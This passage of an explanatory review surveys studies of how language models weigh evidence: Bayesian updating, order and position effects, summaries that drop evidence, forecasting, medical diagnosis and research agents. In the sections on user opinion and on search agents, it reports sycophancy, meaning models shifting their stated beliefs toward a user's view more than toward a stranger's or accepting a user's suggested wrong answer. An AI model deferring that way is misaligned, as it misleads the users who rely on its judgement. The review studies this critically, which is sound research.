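In an ordinary conversation the first answer is visible, so the two errors push in opposite directions. Gemma 3 27B ended 34 points too low when the adviser opposed a hidden answer, but almost exactly right on average when the answer was visible. A study that used only ordinary conversations would have found this model close to Bayesian. In GPT-4o, the weight on disagreement was much the stronger error, and showing the answer did little to offset it.

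OpenAI doesn't release token probabilities for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so the researchers could record only its answers, on 150 questions per condition. Despite its reasoning, o1-preview still favored its earlier answer when that answer was visible. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed, so it could not use the advice.

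This is a small set of models, none newer than early 2025, and no replication on later models seems to have appeared. Two studies with other designs suggest that the balance between the errors varies. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang (2025) found that models' bias towards their own earlier choices depended heavily on the prompt and might be weaker in larger models. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?", which carries very little information about the right price, often led Claude to replace its recommended price with a suggested one, even an implausible one, while ChatGPT revised its price more cautiously.

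### A user's opinion as evidence

When the disagreement comes from the user, sycophancy is another possible cause. But a user's opinion can also be real evidence, so a model that takes it into account isn't necessarily being sycophantic. *BASIL* separates the two by comparing the effect of the user's opinion with that of a third person's. The researchers asked how likely it was that a conversation would end in a certain way, that an action was moral, or that a custom was acceptable in a given country. One version of the prompt contained no opinion, another said that someone with a common first name believed in the outcome, and the last said that the user did ("I believe").

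If the two opinions are equally informative, they should have the same effect, and any extra movement towards the user is sycophancy. The table shows where each model's average shift in log odds would move a belief of 50%.

| Model | After a third person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
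| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

GPT-4o mini shifted its answers almost as far toward a stranger's opinion as toward the user's. A test that only compared answers with and without the user's opinion would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. The two small Llama models hardly responded to the stranger's opinion, so nearly all of their shift was specific to the user.

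The control isn't perfect, because a user who asks about a situation may know more about it than an unknown person with a first name. The sizes of the shifts also depend on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. When they asked five times instead of once, Mistral's total shift in log odds fell from 0.64 to 0.17.

The researchers also compared each stated probability with the posterior calculated from the model's own prior and likelihoods. The user's opinion increased the error when the model had already overshot this posterior, and usually reduced it when the model had fallen short. They describe the second result as being right for the wrong reason. Both results are largely arithmetic, because the calculated posterior leaves out the user's opinion. An upward push moves the stated probability further from a posterior below it and closer to one above it.

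Without any user opinion in the prompt, the models' probabilities were typically 20 to 45 percentage points away from their own calculated posteriors. Adding a user's opinion changed that gap by at most about 6 points in either direction. For these models, sycophancy caused much less of the inconsistency than their handling of the evidence did.

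## The order of evidence and the length of the context

What a model reads first can affect its conclusion even if it gives no answer until it has read all the evidence. To test for this, researchers give a model the same items of evidence in two orders and compare its conclusions. If the items are independent and concern a fixed fact, any difference is an error. The test doesn't require likelihood ratios or a known correct answer, so it also works on ordinary documents. But a difference shows only that at least one conclusion is wrong, not which one, and a model that ignored all the evidence would pass.

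*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that follows Bayes' rule exactly. Both estimated an unknown function from a few measurements. The order of the measurements could change the language model's final state but not the Gaussian process's.

### Weak evidence after strong evidence

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* applies the test to historical criminal trials from the Old Bailey in London. The researchers split each trial into pieces of evidence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how strongly each piece supported or contradicted guilt. Another model acted as the court. It received a third of the evidence in each of three rounds, and after each round it convicted or acquitted based on all the evidence so far. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one condition and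 last in the other. By the end of the third round, the court had received the same evidence in both conditions.

All six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, convicted more often when the evidence for guilt came first, and telling them to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the difference. The size of the order effect is less clear, because only the third round compares the same evidence in two orders. After the first round, GPT-5 with that instruction convicted in 87% of trials in one condition and 22% in the other, but it had read different evidence in each.

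The researchers also report that conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Weak evidence of guilt should never make guilt less likely. In the sale example, suppose that after the newspaper's story, a neighbour mentions that the lights at the company's head office stayed on late. If that is 1.2 times as likely when a sale is under way as when one is not, the belief should rise from 90% to 92%.

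A model could get this wrong in at least two ways. If it averaged the strength of the evidence, it would in effect use a single ratio of about 3.3, between the 9 and the 1.2, and its belief would fall to 77%. If it gave its prior a weight of 0.75 and the new evidence full weight, its belief would fall to 86%. The researchers suggest instead that models discount weak later evidence when it conflicts with their earlier view. But a court that discounted the weak evidence would keep convicting at the same rate.

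The fall may also be partly justified. Gemini's ratings ranged from support to contradiction, so some of the later evidence may have counted against guilt. A court that expected strong evidence and heard only trivial points might also reasonably infer that the prosecution had nothing better.

### Several documents at once

Models often favour the first item when they read several texts together. When Naphade gave four models one web document on each side of a contested question, all of them were more likely to keep their initial answer if the document supporting it came first. The effect was small, with Llama 3.1 70B 3.5% more likely to keep its answer in that order.

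*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) found a similar preference in summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash read sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, and wrote a neutral overview of about 200 words. Ma tested 40 sets, each in all six orders. On a measure of similarity in meaning, an article matched the overview best when it came first, whatever its stance, but whether it came second or third made no difference. The advantage of coming first was only 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and order had no significant effect on measures of shared wording and factual support. The overview may also match the first article better because it opens with that article's framing, without giving its side more weight.

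*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) provides a cleaner test by placing one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list, with nine neutral pieces in a fixed order. In four of the models and settings, including Qwen3 both with and without reasoning, the evidence changed the stated belief more when it came first. A prior weight below 1 would have the opposite effect, because the influence of evidence placed first would fade as the model read the neutral pieces.

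The way a prompt presents the items can considerably change the size of the order effect. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 reliably favoured the first item across ten versions of a test. The effect was enough to move a belief of 50% to 54% or 46% in one version, depending on the order, and to 71% or 29% in another.

Not all models favour the first document, though. Zhao and colleagues tested conflicts between text and knowledge-graph triples, presenting the sources in two orders. Their main results average over the two orders, and they report the difference between them separately. The table shows how many points higher a model scored on the more lenient of their two measures when the correct source came before the false one.

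| Model | False triples | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +20 | 0 |
| Open-Mistral 7B | +10 | +8 |
| GPT-4o | +4 | +1 |
| GPT-5.1 | −5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −8 | −3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | −4 | −2 |
| o3-mini | −1 | 0 |

Open-Mistral 7B favoured the first source in both kinds of conflict, and DeepSeek V3.2 favoured the last. Reasoning roughly halved DeepSeek's order effect, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, had almost none. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because they can depend on the scoring method. For example, with false triples, Llama 3.1 8B's lenient score was 5 points lower when the correct source came first, but its exact-match score was 5 points higher.

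### A single quick judgment

Recency is more common when a small model has to answer immediately. In experiments by Carletti and colleagues with contradictory text and numbers, nearly all of the seven models were more accurate when the correct source came last. The order mattered more for text than for numbers.

Carletti and colleagues also separated a source's place in the prompt from its date. When both sources had timestamps, the models generally did better if the newer source came last. The timestamps already showed which source was newer, so letting position affect the answer was an error. Gemma 2 was the exception, with high accuracy in both orders.

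The small models in the coin experiments of Gupta and colleagues also favoured recent evidence, although that coin really did change.

The direction of the order effect can depend on the question, as an adaptation of a classic experiment shows. In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch described a person to participants with a list of adjectives and found that the earlier ones shaped their impressions most. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) adapted this experiment for three commercial models, using 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three positive and three negative adjectives, but one list began with the positive adjectives and the other with the negative ones. The models either chose between the two candidates or rated each one separately from 1 to 5.

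| Result | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the one with positive adjectives first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Chose the one with negative adjectives first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Rated the one with positive adjectives first higher | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Rated the one with negative adjectives first higher | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Rated both the same | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

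GPT-4o therefore showed primacy when it compared the candidates and recency when it rated them. Claude always refused to choose, pointing out that the candidates had exactly the same characteristics, which is a sound response. But when it rated candidates separately and couldn't compare the lists, it also favoured those whose good qualities came last.

Hämäläinen suggests that training models to predict the next token may lead them to give nearby words more weight. This fits the separate ratings, where the description comes right before the answer, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o's choices. No study has put the same models through all these tasks, so it's unclear how much of the difference between primacy and recency comes from the task and how much from the model.

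### Lost in the middle

A passage's position in a long prompt can also affect whether the model uses it at all. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle". *TimeStampEval* (2025) describes other tests from the period that hid one fact in a long text. In one, Claude 2.1 found the fact 27% of the time.

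By 2025, newer models had largely overcome this problem in simple searches. According to *TimeStampEval*, OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 finds a hidden fact anywhere in a text of a million tokens. But the questions in these tests ask for the hidden fact, so they don't test whether a model that is asked if a company was sold would notice a denial hundreds of pages into a document.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that the effect comes partly from what models learn to retrieve in training. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 words. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, which made every position equally important. The other was to repeat only the last few words before a marker, so later words mattered more.

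Models trained on the first task tended to begin their answers with the start of the list, and those trained on the second remembered the end best. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks remembered the beginning and end better than the middle. Llama 3.2 1B still recalled almost everything, but it began its answers at either end of the list.

The preference for the end follows directly from the second task, but the preference for the beginning is harder to explain because the first task rewards all positions equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it partly to the fact that each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which lets the first tokens influence everything that follows. The first tokens also attract a large share of the model's attention even when they carry little meaning, an effect called an attention sink. Disrupting these sinks removed the preference for the beginning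 and made the models worse at repeating the whole list, but it didn't affect recall of the last few words.

Attention sinks can't be the whole explanation, because *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports the same U-shaped pattern in Falcon Mamba 7B, which has no attention mechanism. Salvatore and colleagues also found a preference for the beginning in a recurrent network, which reads text one item at a time, but not in T5, which reads its input in both directions.

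The usual measurements of order effects can miss a U-shaped pattern, in which the first and last pieces of evidence have more influence than those in the middle. A single number, such as the prior weight or the memory parameter in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), can describe primacy or recency, but not both in the same sequence. Reversing the order of two documents can't reveal the pattern either, because neither document is in the middle.

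### Missing a passage or giving it too little weight

When a contrary passage doesn't change a model's answer, the model may have failed to find the passage, or found it and given it too little weight. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened.

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on texts of about 1,000 and 25,000 words. Each text contained two contradictory facts, and the models were asked a question that either fact would answer. With the short texts, they almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. With the long texts, some models more often gave neither answer, which suggests that they failed to find the facts. When models gave only one answer, they might have either missed the other fact or rejected it. The prompt also told them to answer "with only the full name", which discouraged them from mentioning a conflict.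 Without that instruction, they mentioned more conflicts but still left most of them unmentioned.

Naphade tested more directly whether models noticed the disagreement. The models detected conflicts between documents over 89.8% of the time and correctly identified which side a document supported over 76.2% of the time. So the order effect in that study probably comes mostly from how the models weighed the documents, not from missing the opposing one. But a model that notices a conflict when asked about it may still not account for it in its main answer. Similarly, in Chao and colleagues' study of outdated memories, one memory system often retrieved the remark showing that the user's situation had changed but still answered wrongly.

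Some systems shorten long documents or conversation histories before a model uses them, and the model can't weigh any evidence the shortened version leaves out. *KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured these omissions. The researchers had models shorten texts averaging about 3,100 tokens and checked whether the shortened versions kept every statement needed to answer a question. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, kept them all in only 66.8% of cases. The texts were far shorter than the models' context limits, so the omissions weren't caused by exceeding those limits.

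In one part of the test, an ambiguous name could refer to two different things, and the model had to keep the evidence about both. With one exception, three smaller models kept the earlier evidence more often than the later evidence, by 2.5 to 10.6 percentage points. When the two sets of evidence were at opposite ends of the text, Gemma 4 E4B kept the later set 1.3 points more often. This primacy effect comes from how the models select evidence to keep, not from how they weigh it.

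Contrary evidence may be especially easy to lose when it is brief and the text is shortened. In another part of the test, some views had long supporting passages and others had only a single sentence. On questions about rules that differed between regions, GPT-5.4 mini kept all the views in 22.6% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in 65.8%. A model that later read only the shortened text could update correctly on what it saw and still reach the wrong belief.

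### Drift over many turns

In a long interaction, a model's beliefs can also change gradually, without any single decisive piece of evidence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes changes that occur when another agent deliberately tries to shift the model's position from those that occur when the model comes across information while reading or doing research. The study counts any change in the model's stated position or its actions as a belief shift. A shift isn't necessarily an error, because someone who reads relevant evidence for hours should often change their mind. To identify an error, researchers need to know how far the reading should have moved the belief.

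Games with known rules provide that standard. In one experiment in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, a model and an opponent each chose between two actions each round. The opponent was one of two types, which chose the actions with different probabilities, so each of the opponent's choices was evidence about its type. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the opponent's type from the model's internal state, and treated the probe's predictions as the model's internal belief.

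Llama 3.1 70B updated this internal belief by close to the Bayesian amount in the early rounds, but by too little later. The correlation between the actual and correct updates fell below half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in a poker game and a word game. The model's stated beliefs also became less Bayesian over time. The prompts stayed short throughout, so the decline doesn't seem to come from a long context.

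The smaller updates might mean that the model gave later evidence less weight, but a constant prior weight below 1 could produce a similar pattern. For example, a model might give new evidence its full weight but have a prior weight of 0.75, when each action has a likelihood ratio of 2 or 1/2.

| Belief before the action | Action | Bayes' rule | Prior weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Supporting | 67% | 67% |
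| 90% | Supporting | 95% | 91% |
| 90% | Contrary | 82% | 72% |

When the prior is 50%, the prior weight makes no difference. When it is 90%, the model moves too little after a supporting action and too far after a contrary one. As a game continues, the model's beliefs favour the right type more often, and supporting actions are more common than contrary ones. So the average update across many games would look too small, even if neither weight had changed. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to estimate both weights in each round, or at least report the supporting and contrary actions separately.

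The probe may also contribute to the decline. Its confidence depends on how clearly the model's internal state represents the opponent's type, so it may stop rising while evidence is still accumulating. In a related test, the researchers measured how easily a probe could recover each of the opponent's past actions after 15 rounds. The first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover, and those in the middle were the hardest. The same U-shaped pattern appears in long texts, although this history was short.

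## Forecasting, diagnosis and research agents

In forecasting, diagnosis and research, a model has to judge for itself how strong the evidence is, and often also what to look for and when to stop. Tests on these tasks therefore cover steps that the coin and protein experiments left out. But researchers rarely know what the correct update would have been, so they compare the model's answer with something else, such as a crowd's forecast or the eventual outcome. These comparisons can reveal a bad conclusion but seldom show how much the model should have updated.

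### Forecasts after a news story

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news articles. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for news from the preceding week, and kept the article most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 pairs covering 203 questions.

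Yuan and colleagues had each model make one forecast as of the question's date, without news, and another as of a news article's date, with the article's headline. They compared the change between the two forecasts with the change in the human crowd's forecast. They didn't use the outcome as the standard, because a forecast of 100% is overconfident when the evidence supports 60%, even if the event happens.

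The researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of them trained to reason, and concluded that the updates were inconsistent or too small. On average, every model's forecasts were further from the crowd's after it read the news than before. The models' stated updates (up, down or no change) matched the direction of the crowd's in only 22 to 35% of cases, while random choices would match in a third. The models often got the direction of the news wrong, which is a different fault from updating too little. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, the best model matched the crowd in almost 49% of cases.

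The crowd is also an imperfect guide to how much a model should update. It could follow all the news between the two dates and see the deadline approaching, while the model saw one headline, so a smaller change may have been reasonable. Giving the models all the collected headlines didn't generally help, and the two larger reasoning models matched the crowd less often. Yuan and colleagues also rescaled the crowd's probabilities, so that a rise from 50% to 90% counts as 20 points and a fall from 50% to 10% as 41, but they did not rescale the models' answers this way.

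### Updating in words or by formula

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested newer models and scored their forecasts against real outcomes. The forecasting agent searches the web for up to ten steps. After each step, it rewrites a short summary containing a probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. The model chooses each new probability without using a formula.

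Murphy then replayed the same search results for 80 questions and updated by Bayes' rule instead. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, and separately if it were no. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating and used their ratio as the likelihood ratio. Murphy also tried different evidence weights and kept the one that worked best on these questions. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better), calculated from the index Murphy reports.

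| Method | Best evidence weight | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Updating in words | – | 0.088 |
| Bayes' rule, using summaries of the results and of earlier evidence | 0.35 | 0.117 |
| Bayes' rule, using the raw results | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| Starting probability, ignoring the search results | 0 | 0.136 |

Updating in words beat the formula, even though Murphy chose the formula's weights on the same questions used for scoring, which gave the formula an advantage. One reason for the low weights is that search results overlap. Suppose each of ten results has ratings of 8 and 2, which give a ratio of 3.4. At full weight, the ten results together multiply the odds by about 200,000. If all ten repeat a single report, they should multiply the odds by only 3.4, which corresponds to a weight of 0.1 on each result.

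But overlap can't explain everything. In another version, the ratings accounted for all the earlier raw results, which should have removed the double counting, yet the best weight for them was zero, meaning they didn't help. The problem was probably the ratings rather than Bayes' rule. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that exact Bayes often does worse when the likelihoods come from the model.

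A better forecast doesn't mean that each update was the right size. In one example, the agent had to predict whether the site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Its estimate fell from 50% to 5% after the first search, which suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. The estimate rose to 65% when the agent found the executive order requiring the new name and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. That rise implies a likelihood ratio of about 35.

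The probability then stayed at 65% for several steps, even after the agent learned that WorldAtlas used static map images. The agent didn't combine this with other signs that the maps needed manual editing until it submitted its forecast, when it lowered the probability to 28%. The site didn't make the change in time. The final forecast was the best of five attempts, but the agent had much of the contrary evidence before it took it into account.

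### Diagnosing too early

When evidence arrives in stages, a model can reach a wrong conclusion by stopping too soon or by weighing the evidence badly. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated these faults in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, using 1,050 published medical cases. They split each case into about 26 observations and revealed them one at a time. After each observation, the model either waited or ended the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses.

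Three other models marked the earliest point at which the observations left only one possible diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. That point came, on average, at the 21st observation. All nine tested models sometimes answered before it. The table also shows the results when the researchers repeated those cases and blocked any diagnosis until the evidence was sufficient.

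| Model | Cases answered too early | Accuracy of the early answers | Accuracy when made to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99% | 10% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37% | 47% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% | 37% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17% | 46% | 77% |

These early answers were right less than half the time, and those of Qwen3 8B were no better than picking one of the ten options at random. Answering early can be reasonable, because a doctor can be 95% sure before ruling out every alternative, but this task had no penalty for waiting.

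Feng and colleagues also looked at the cases where the early diagnosis was wrong. They showed each model the evidence up to the sufficient point in a new conversation, without its earlier answer. With this evidence, which they had not waited to see the first time, the models ranked the right diagnosis first in 49 to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. In the rest, they either weighed the evidence badly or lacked the medical knowledge. Because the new conversation left out the earlier answer, the result doesn't show whether a model would have abandoned a diagnosis it had already given.

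Reasoning made early answers more common. Seven models answered too early in 94 to 99.7% of cases when they used reasoning, and six of them became less accurate. The accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash's submitted diagnoses fell from 71% to 29%. Reasoning helped models weigh results in the coin and protein tasks, but here it seems to have made them more likely to settle on an answer. The exact rates depend heavily on the run. In a later comparison in the same paper, Kimi K2.6 answered too early in 50% of cases without any blocking, while Claude Opus 4.8 never answered in 60% of cases.

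The order of the evidence also affected when models stopped more than it affected what they believed. Shuffling the observations that came before the sufficient point changed the outcome in 29 to 53% of cases. When both runs reached that point, the model's probabilities were nearly the same in either order. Some of these changes in outcome probably reflect general instability, since reassigning the letters of the ten options changed 10 to 29% of outcomes.

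Another experiment tested how models weigh evidence by adding an observation that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, in either a weak or a strong version. When added early, the strong version raised the probability of that diagnosis by 11 to 25 percentage points more than the weak one. After all the original evidence had arrived, 4 to 13 points of the difference remained, even though that evidence ruled the diagnosis out.

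Models also reacted to misleading observations that came after the decisive evidence. In one case, dye injected into a woman's womb showed up in her bowel, which revealed an abnormal passage between a fallopian tube and the bowel. The misleading observation described an inflamed cervix, which suggested the wrong diagnosis, chronic cervicitis. A patient could have both conditions, so a model might reasonably accept the cervicitis, but it had no reason to doubt the passage. Across the 318 cases in this experiment, strong misleading observations added late made models 4 to 18 points less likely to rank the correct diagnosis first at the end than weak ones did.

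### Research agents with evidence they do not use

Agents that run experiments can gather the evidence they need and still reach the wrong conclusion. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, using simulated organisms with 20 genes and three measurable traits. Each organism had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, in which it raised or lowered gene activity, blocked genes or switched on signals. It then had to name the fault before proposing a treatment.

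All seven models tested were better at treating organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty organisms but scored only 55% on diagnosis. A treatment can work by compensating for a fault elsewhere in the network, so success doesn't show that the agent understood the cause.

Because the researchers had built the organisms, they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from others that fitted the initial readings. Where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one before giving their diagnosis in 91% of sessions. Only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. Agents typically ran 16 more experiments after the first distinguishing one, so they had time to use the result. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. All three results fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008, but 14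 experiments later the agent still blamed G008.

To locate the problem, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models records of earlier sessions with varying amounts of help.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 97 to 100% |
| The full record, two possible faults and what each predicts | 88 to 100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51 to 74% |
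| The full record only | 37 to 77% |
| Only the results of its own experiments | 9 to 58% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it if they were told what each fault predicted. Without those predictions, some did little better than guessing between the two faults. The models had trouble working out the likelihoods, whereas Edwards attributed people's errors mostly to how they combined the evidence.

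The 91% figure oversimplifies the failure. A result counted if it ruled out one competing fault, even if others remained possible. The researchers also knew the whole network when they identified these results, while the agents had to infer it from their experiments. A program that knew the form of the equations and systematically blocked and boosted every gene scored only 10% on diagnosis. Nobody calculated how confident a perfect Bayesian with the agents' information would have been, so the study can't show how far the agents' beliefs should have moved.

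The models also had trouble recognising results that favoured neither fault. Given such a result and both predictions, they correctly called it undetermined only 30 to 53% of the time. When they started with a working hypothesis, they abandoned it in 5 to 13 of 43 such cases.

### Over-reaction to new measurements

Real laboratory data gave a clearer sign of over-updating. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on finding the best combination of components, such as the solvent and base for a chemical reaction. The models chose a few combinations in each of ten rounds and received measurements from existing datasets. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each component being in the best combination.

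The researchers used the Martingale Score and a related measure called excess movement, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the squared change in a probability p, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p). For a Bayesian, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty on average. For example, a reader who gives the company sale a 75% chance and waits for tomorrow's newspaper can expect both to be 0.107.

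Both measures indicated over-reaction in every version of the task, including one that replaced the chemistry with words such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". This held after the researchers corrected for random errors in their estimates of the models' beliefs.

The beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones, which suggests another explanation, that the models were too confident before they saw any data. Suppose a model starts out 60% sure that a certain solvent is best, when its knowledge of chemistry justifies only 20%. If its belief falls to 20% once the data arrive, the new belief may be exactly right, but both measures would count the fall as over-reaction because they can't distinguish too strong a response to data from too much confidence beforehand.

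The measurements also affected what the models did next. In 92% of their reasoning texts, the models said they intended to explore, but they mostly chose combinations close to those already in the prompt. When the researchers removed the list of past results and let the models learn from the data only through a statistical tool, the models explored much more, but their performance did not clearly improve.

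### Choosing which evidence to look for

An agent that chooses its own evidence can also avoid finding out that it is wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested this with a game in which models proposed sets of three numbers to discover a hidden rule. Suppose a model guesses "even numbers that rise by two", but the rule is "any rising numbers". Both rules allow 8, 10, 12, so a "yes" to that example has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favors neither rule. A "yes" to 1, 5, 20 would refute the guess, because only the actual rule allows it.

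In a game where models had to find a hidden rule, they mostly proposed examples that fitted their guess. In reasoning mode, Qwen3 32B proposed about seven such examples for each one that didn't fit. Models that proposed more examples that didn't fit their guess found the rule more often, and prompts that encouraged this raised the average success rate in reasoning mode from 42% to 56%. Examples that fit a guess can also refute it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, but the rules in this game were generally broad.

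Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models that searched small collections of invented documents. In one experiment, the first page of results contained a document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and a neutral one. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first made models choose that answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with reliable results. When the prompt contained all the relevant documents in full, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one model.

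This doesn't prove that searching itself makes models more sensitive to order. The agents could make only three searches or document openings, so they might read one document on each side and have no good reason to prefer either. When the prompt included all the documents, the evidence was less evenly balanced. In Xiao and Yu's example, three documents supported the right answer and two supported the wrong one. Several models often declined to choose while searching, which is a sensible response to a tie.

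In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer but expressed doubt and asked the agent to check. The table shows how many percentage points three measures fell compared with when the user made no suggestion.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches found contrary evidence | Opened contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
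| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The models failed in three different ways, which the final answers alone would not show. The two GPT models often failed to find the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but opened it less often. MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 mostly opened it and still gave more wrong answers. Only this last failure clearly concerns how a model weighs evidence, and even there a model might reasonably use the user's opinion to decide between two similar sets of documents. The GPT models' failure may have been partly due to the search tool, which matched keywords, because a query containing the suggested name tends to return documents that support it.

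Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis affected models differently. Qwen3-Next opened contrary evidence 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened hardly any more of that evidence. MiniMax M2.5 opened it 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

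## How updating differs with model size

The size of a language model usually means its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Developers often release the same model in several sizes, called a family, and some researchers have run the same test on every size in a family. Comparing models within a family is safer than comparing across families, because their training differs less.

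### Base models

Imran and colleagues found the clearest improvement with size. They measured how well a base model's updates correlate with the updates its own likelihoods imply. This coefficient rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (r = 0.906). Larger models scored higher within each family, except that the largest GPT-2 scored lower than the next largest.

The table compares a small and a large model from each family. The last column is a calculation from the published figures, explained below.

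| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Error compared with never updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 to 1.6 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.33 | 84% to 65% |
| Pythia | 0.2 to 12 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.34 to 0.40 | 77% to 55% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 to 10 | 0.59 to 0.69 | 0.30 to 0.35 | 66% to 56% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 to 8 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.38 to 0.46 | 57% to 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 to 15 | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.39 to 0.48 | 56% to 46% |

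The slope, which is 1 under Bayes' rule, rose slightly with model size in every family but GPT-2. In Llama 3 it rose from 0.381 to 0.457. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, a belief of 50% would rise to 70% in the smaller model and 73% in the larger one, when it should rise to 90%. If the slope kept growing at that rate, it would reach 1 only in a model several hundred thousand times larger. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but it suggests that increasing model size alone would reduce under-updating only slowly.

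This small rise in slope overstates how much more the larger models updated. The slope equals the correlation between observed and expected updates multiplied by the ratio of their spreads (observed to expected). In Llama 3, the slope rose by 20%, but the ratio rose by only 7%, and the rest came from the higher correlation. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the ratio fell. So increasing model size mainly made the updates correlate better with the expected ones, and did not consistently make them larger.

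Pythia is the most useful family here because its developers trained every size on the same data in the same order, so differences in data can't explain why its correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.68. Differences in training between families also matter, since the Llama 3 model with 1.2 billion parameters did almost as well as the Pythia model with 12 billion. Imran and colleagues also found that the coefficient rose with scores on four of six common benchmarks, including tests of science and mathematics. Among the Pythia models, it tended to rise during training, but the trend was not statistically significant.

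### Why a better correlation can come with a larger error

In an earlier version of the same project, Imran and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that larger models were less consistent with Bayes' rule. They had measured consistency by the average squared difference between the expected and observed updates. One summary of that version gives three possible reasons for the result. Models that have learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. Training on text may also encourage rules of thumb over consistent probabilities, and token probabilities may be a poor measure of belief in an abstract claim.

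The later version instead attributes the result to the measure, because squared error favours vague models. The table illustrates this with two invented models that read four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Vague model: odds should change by | Odds do change by | Confident model: odds should change by | Odds do change by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | × 2 | × 2 | × 16 | × 4 |
| Second | × 2 | × 1 | × 16 | × 4 |
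| Third | × 1/2 | × 1 | × 1/16 | × 1/4 |
| Fourth | × 1/2 | × 1/2 | × 1/16 | × 1/4 |

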